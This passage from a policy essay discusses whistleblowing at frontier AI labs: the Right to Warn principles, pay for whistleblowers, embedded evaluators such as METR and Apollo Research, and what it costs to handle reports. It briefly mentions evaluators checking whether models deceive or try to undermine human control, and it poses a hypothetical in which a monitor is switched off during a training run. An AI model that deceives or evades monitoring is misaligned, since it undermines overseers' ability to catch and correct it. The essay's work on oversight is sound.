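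Taking a course on internal whistleblowing can itself seem dangerous. According to AIWI, at least one former lab insider said that managers would automatically find out if someone took the company's course. A lab can avoid singling anyone out by requiring all staff to take it.

Managers' behaviour probably matters more than a workshop, because the surveyed US federal employees cared most about whether a report would achieve anything. If a head of pre-training postpones a run by two days because a recruiter asked a good question, and tells the whole company why, staff have a reason to ask questions of their own.

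### Paying whistleblowers

Since money can discourage staff from objecting, financial rewards might encourage them to speak up. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, but the gap is large, and laboratory experiments have also found that rewards increase reporting.

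Small rewards may discourage people from reporting misconduct. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel tested different incentives on more than 2,000 employees in hypothetical cases. When people already found the misconduct morally offensive, a low payment could be less effective than no payment, perhaps because it made them see reporting as a poorly paid transaction rather than a duty.

The bigger difficulty at AI labs is that these rewards are a share of a fine. California pays no reward from its fines on labs, but even a 30% share of the $1 million maximum would be $300,000, a twentieth of the $6 million in unvested equity that the pre-training engineer could lose. The fine would have to reach $20 million for the reward to cover that loss, even if the engineer were certain to win. A reckless training run that breaks no law would lead to no fine, and so to no reward.

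Legislators could pay a fixed sum for information that reveals a serious danger, even if no law has been broken. Someone would have to decide which warnings were serious, possibly years before anyone could know. A reward could also tempt people to wait until a problem grew, or to go to the government without giving colleagues a chance to fix it. Replacing the lost pay of people who suffer retaliation would remove much of the cost of speaking up and would tempt them less.

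### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

*A Right to Warn* (June 2024) asked AI companies to commit to four principles but did not ask for rewards. Eleven of its thirteen signers were from OpenAI, and the other two were Neel Nanda and Ramana Kumar, a former Google DeepMind employee.

| Principle | How far frontier labs had adopted it by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| No agreements that stop people from criticising the company over risks, and no use of vested pay to punish criticism | Partly. OpenAI released most former staff from their promises, and Google has said it will ease its terms for new hires. Meta has enforced an agreement against a former director. |
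| An anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation | Partly. OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous tools, but the reports go first to company officials. |
| A culture of open criticism, in which people can discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets | Partly. Many staff have signed public statements, but three dismissed researchers say OpenAI's rules on outside contact were unclear. |
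| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | No frontier lab appears to have promised this. |

The second principle would help the most people outside safety teams. AIWI quotes the signers' request for a "verifiably anonymous process", one in which employees could check that the company can't identify them. An independent recipient would also know more about monitoring than a journalist and have less at stake than an executive.

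The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide that the other processes had failed and then publish a secret that rivals could use. The signers accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should use it first. Labs that dislike the fourth principle therefore have a good reason to adopt the second, which calls for such a process.

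### Evaluators inside the labs

The closest arrangement to the independent organisation in the letter began in late 2026, when Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it did this because it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything, since some information would help attackers or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools.

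Sam Altman promised on 12 September to give evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

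| Evaluator | Task | Main limit on what it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the risks of Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably test its monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice | It needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to use what employees say |
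| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment, and it removed a lot. But METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR was also free to disagree publicly about Anthropic's warning threshold, so the arrangement allows criticism, even if readers can't check all of the reasoning.

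Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December, and takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish those requests and which ones OpenAI refused. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive an unredacted version of the findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. The committee will therefore learn about internal-only models even though the public won't. That matters because Mills's sources were most worried about unreleased models.

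### Can any employee talk to them?

At OpenAI, an employee can't count on approaching the evaluators in confidence. NPR reports that if someone who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. The evaluators also have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could see what staff are worried about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the list.

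Suppose the pre-training engineer knows that a monitor was switched off for two days during a run. If the engineer isn't on the list and tells Apollo, OpenAI will find out about the contact. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can listen, but it can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces these terms. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

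The rule on publication is fairly sensible. Employees misremember things, and a published rumour could damage the company unfairly. Logs would show whether the monitor was off, and Apollo has access to monitoring systems. The rule on contact is harder to defend, because it leaves out the people whose concerns nobody anticipated. After the October dismissals, few employees without approval will want their employer to learn that they sought out an evaluator.

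Anthropic gives METR broader access, including interviews with some employees, but it doesn't appear to have publicly promised that any employee may speak to METR in confidence.

Both labs could fix this without spending much time. If the evaluators interviewed all 40 members of a pre-training team for half an hour each, the interviews would take 20 hours, and a manager couldn't tell who had raised a problem. The evaluators could also ask everyone the same question about risks outside their own work, so that nobody had to decide whether it was their place to mention one.

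### What wider reporting would cost

Sharing confidential information with more people increases the risk that it will leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models in March, and in May searched its systems for weaknesses and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that works with several labs is an especially attractive target, because one successful attack could expose confidential information from all of them.

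Some reports would be dangerous to share. For example, to show that a model can help design a virus, an employee might have to include the design. A lab could ask people to describe the kind of danger in the report and leave the details on a secure company system, where a cleared reviewer can read them. Keeping the details there gives the company some control over the evidence, so the reviewer would need a copy that managers can't alter.

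False alarms are the drawback that labs can estimate best, because other companies count their reports. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed 134 companies that received 8,095 whistleblower reports in a year. Investigations took 49 days on average, and companies confirmed about 24% of the investigated reports that the whistleblower law covered. Some of the other 76% may also have been true, since investigators can fail to find proof of a real problem. At most companies, the most common subject was mistreatment or a workplace dispute, so the figures may not apply to concerns about AI.

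The median company in ASIC's survey received 0.22 reports per 100 employees. Among North American clients of NAVEX, the company that provides Anthropic's reporting software, the median was 2.56. At those rates, a lab with 5,300 employees would get between 12 and 136 reports a year. Easier reporting could raise the number. Companies with a dedicated web page for reports had a median of 0.32 per 100 employees and those without one had a median of 0.05, with a gap among companies of every size.

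Suppose a lab encourages everyone to report and gets 200 reports a year. If each takes ten hours to assess, that is 2,000 hours of work, or about one full-time reviewer. This excludes the time of specialists the reviewer has to consult and the extra hours needed for a few serious cases that take far longer than ten hours. The table adds invented figures for both.

| Work | Hours a year |
| --- | --- |
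| First review of 200 reports, at ten hours each | 2,000 |
| Specialists' help, at four hours per report | 800 |
| Ten serious cases, at 300 extra hours each | 3,000 |
| Total | 5,800 |

The lab would now need about three full-time people, still only around 0.05% of its staff. Losing 800 hours of the specialists' time may be a bigger loss than it looks, because they come from the small team that runs the monitoring. Reports also arrive unevenly. If 60 came in during the week after a serious incident, one reviewer would need 15 weeks to get through them, and might reach the most urgent one last. Someone would have to spend a few minutes on each report the day it arrived to decide the order.

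Mistaken pauses could cost much more than reading reports. If an idle computing cluster wastes $5 million a day, a false alarm that stops a run for three days costs $15 million, though the lab could recover some of that by using the chips for other work. A lab can still let any employee, including a recruiter or a salesperson, trigger a quick review, and leave the decision to pause to a few named people who must record their reasons.
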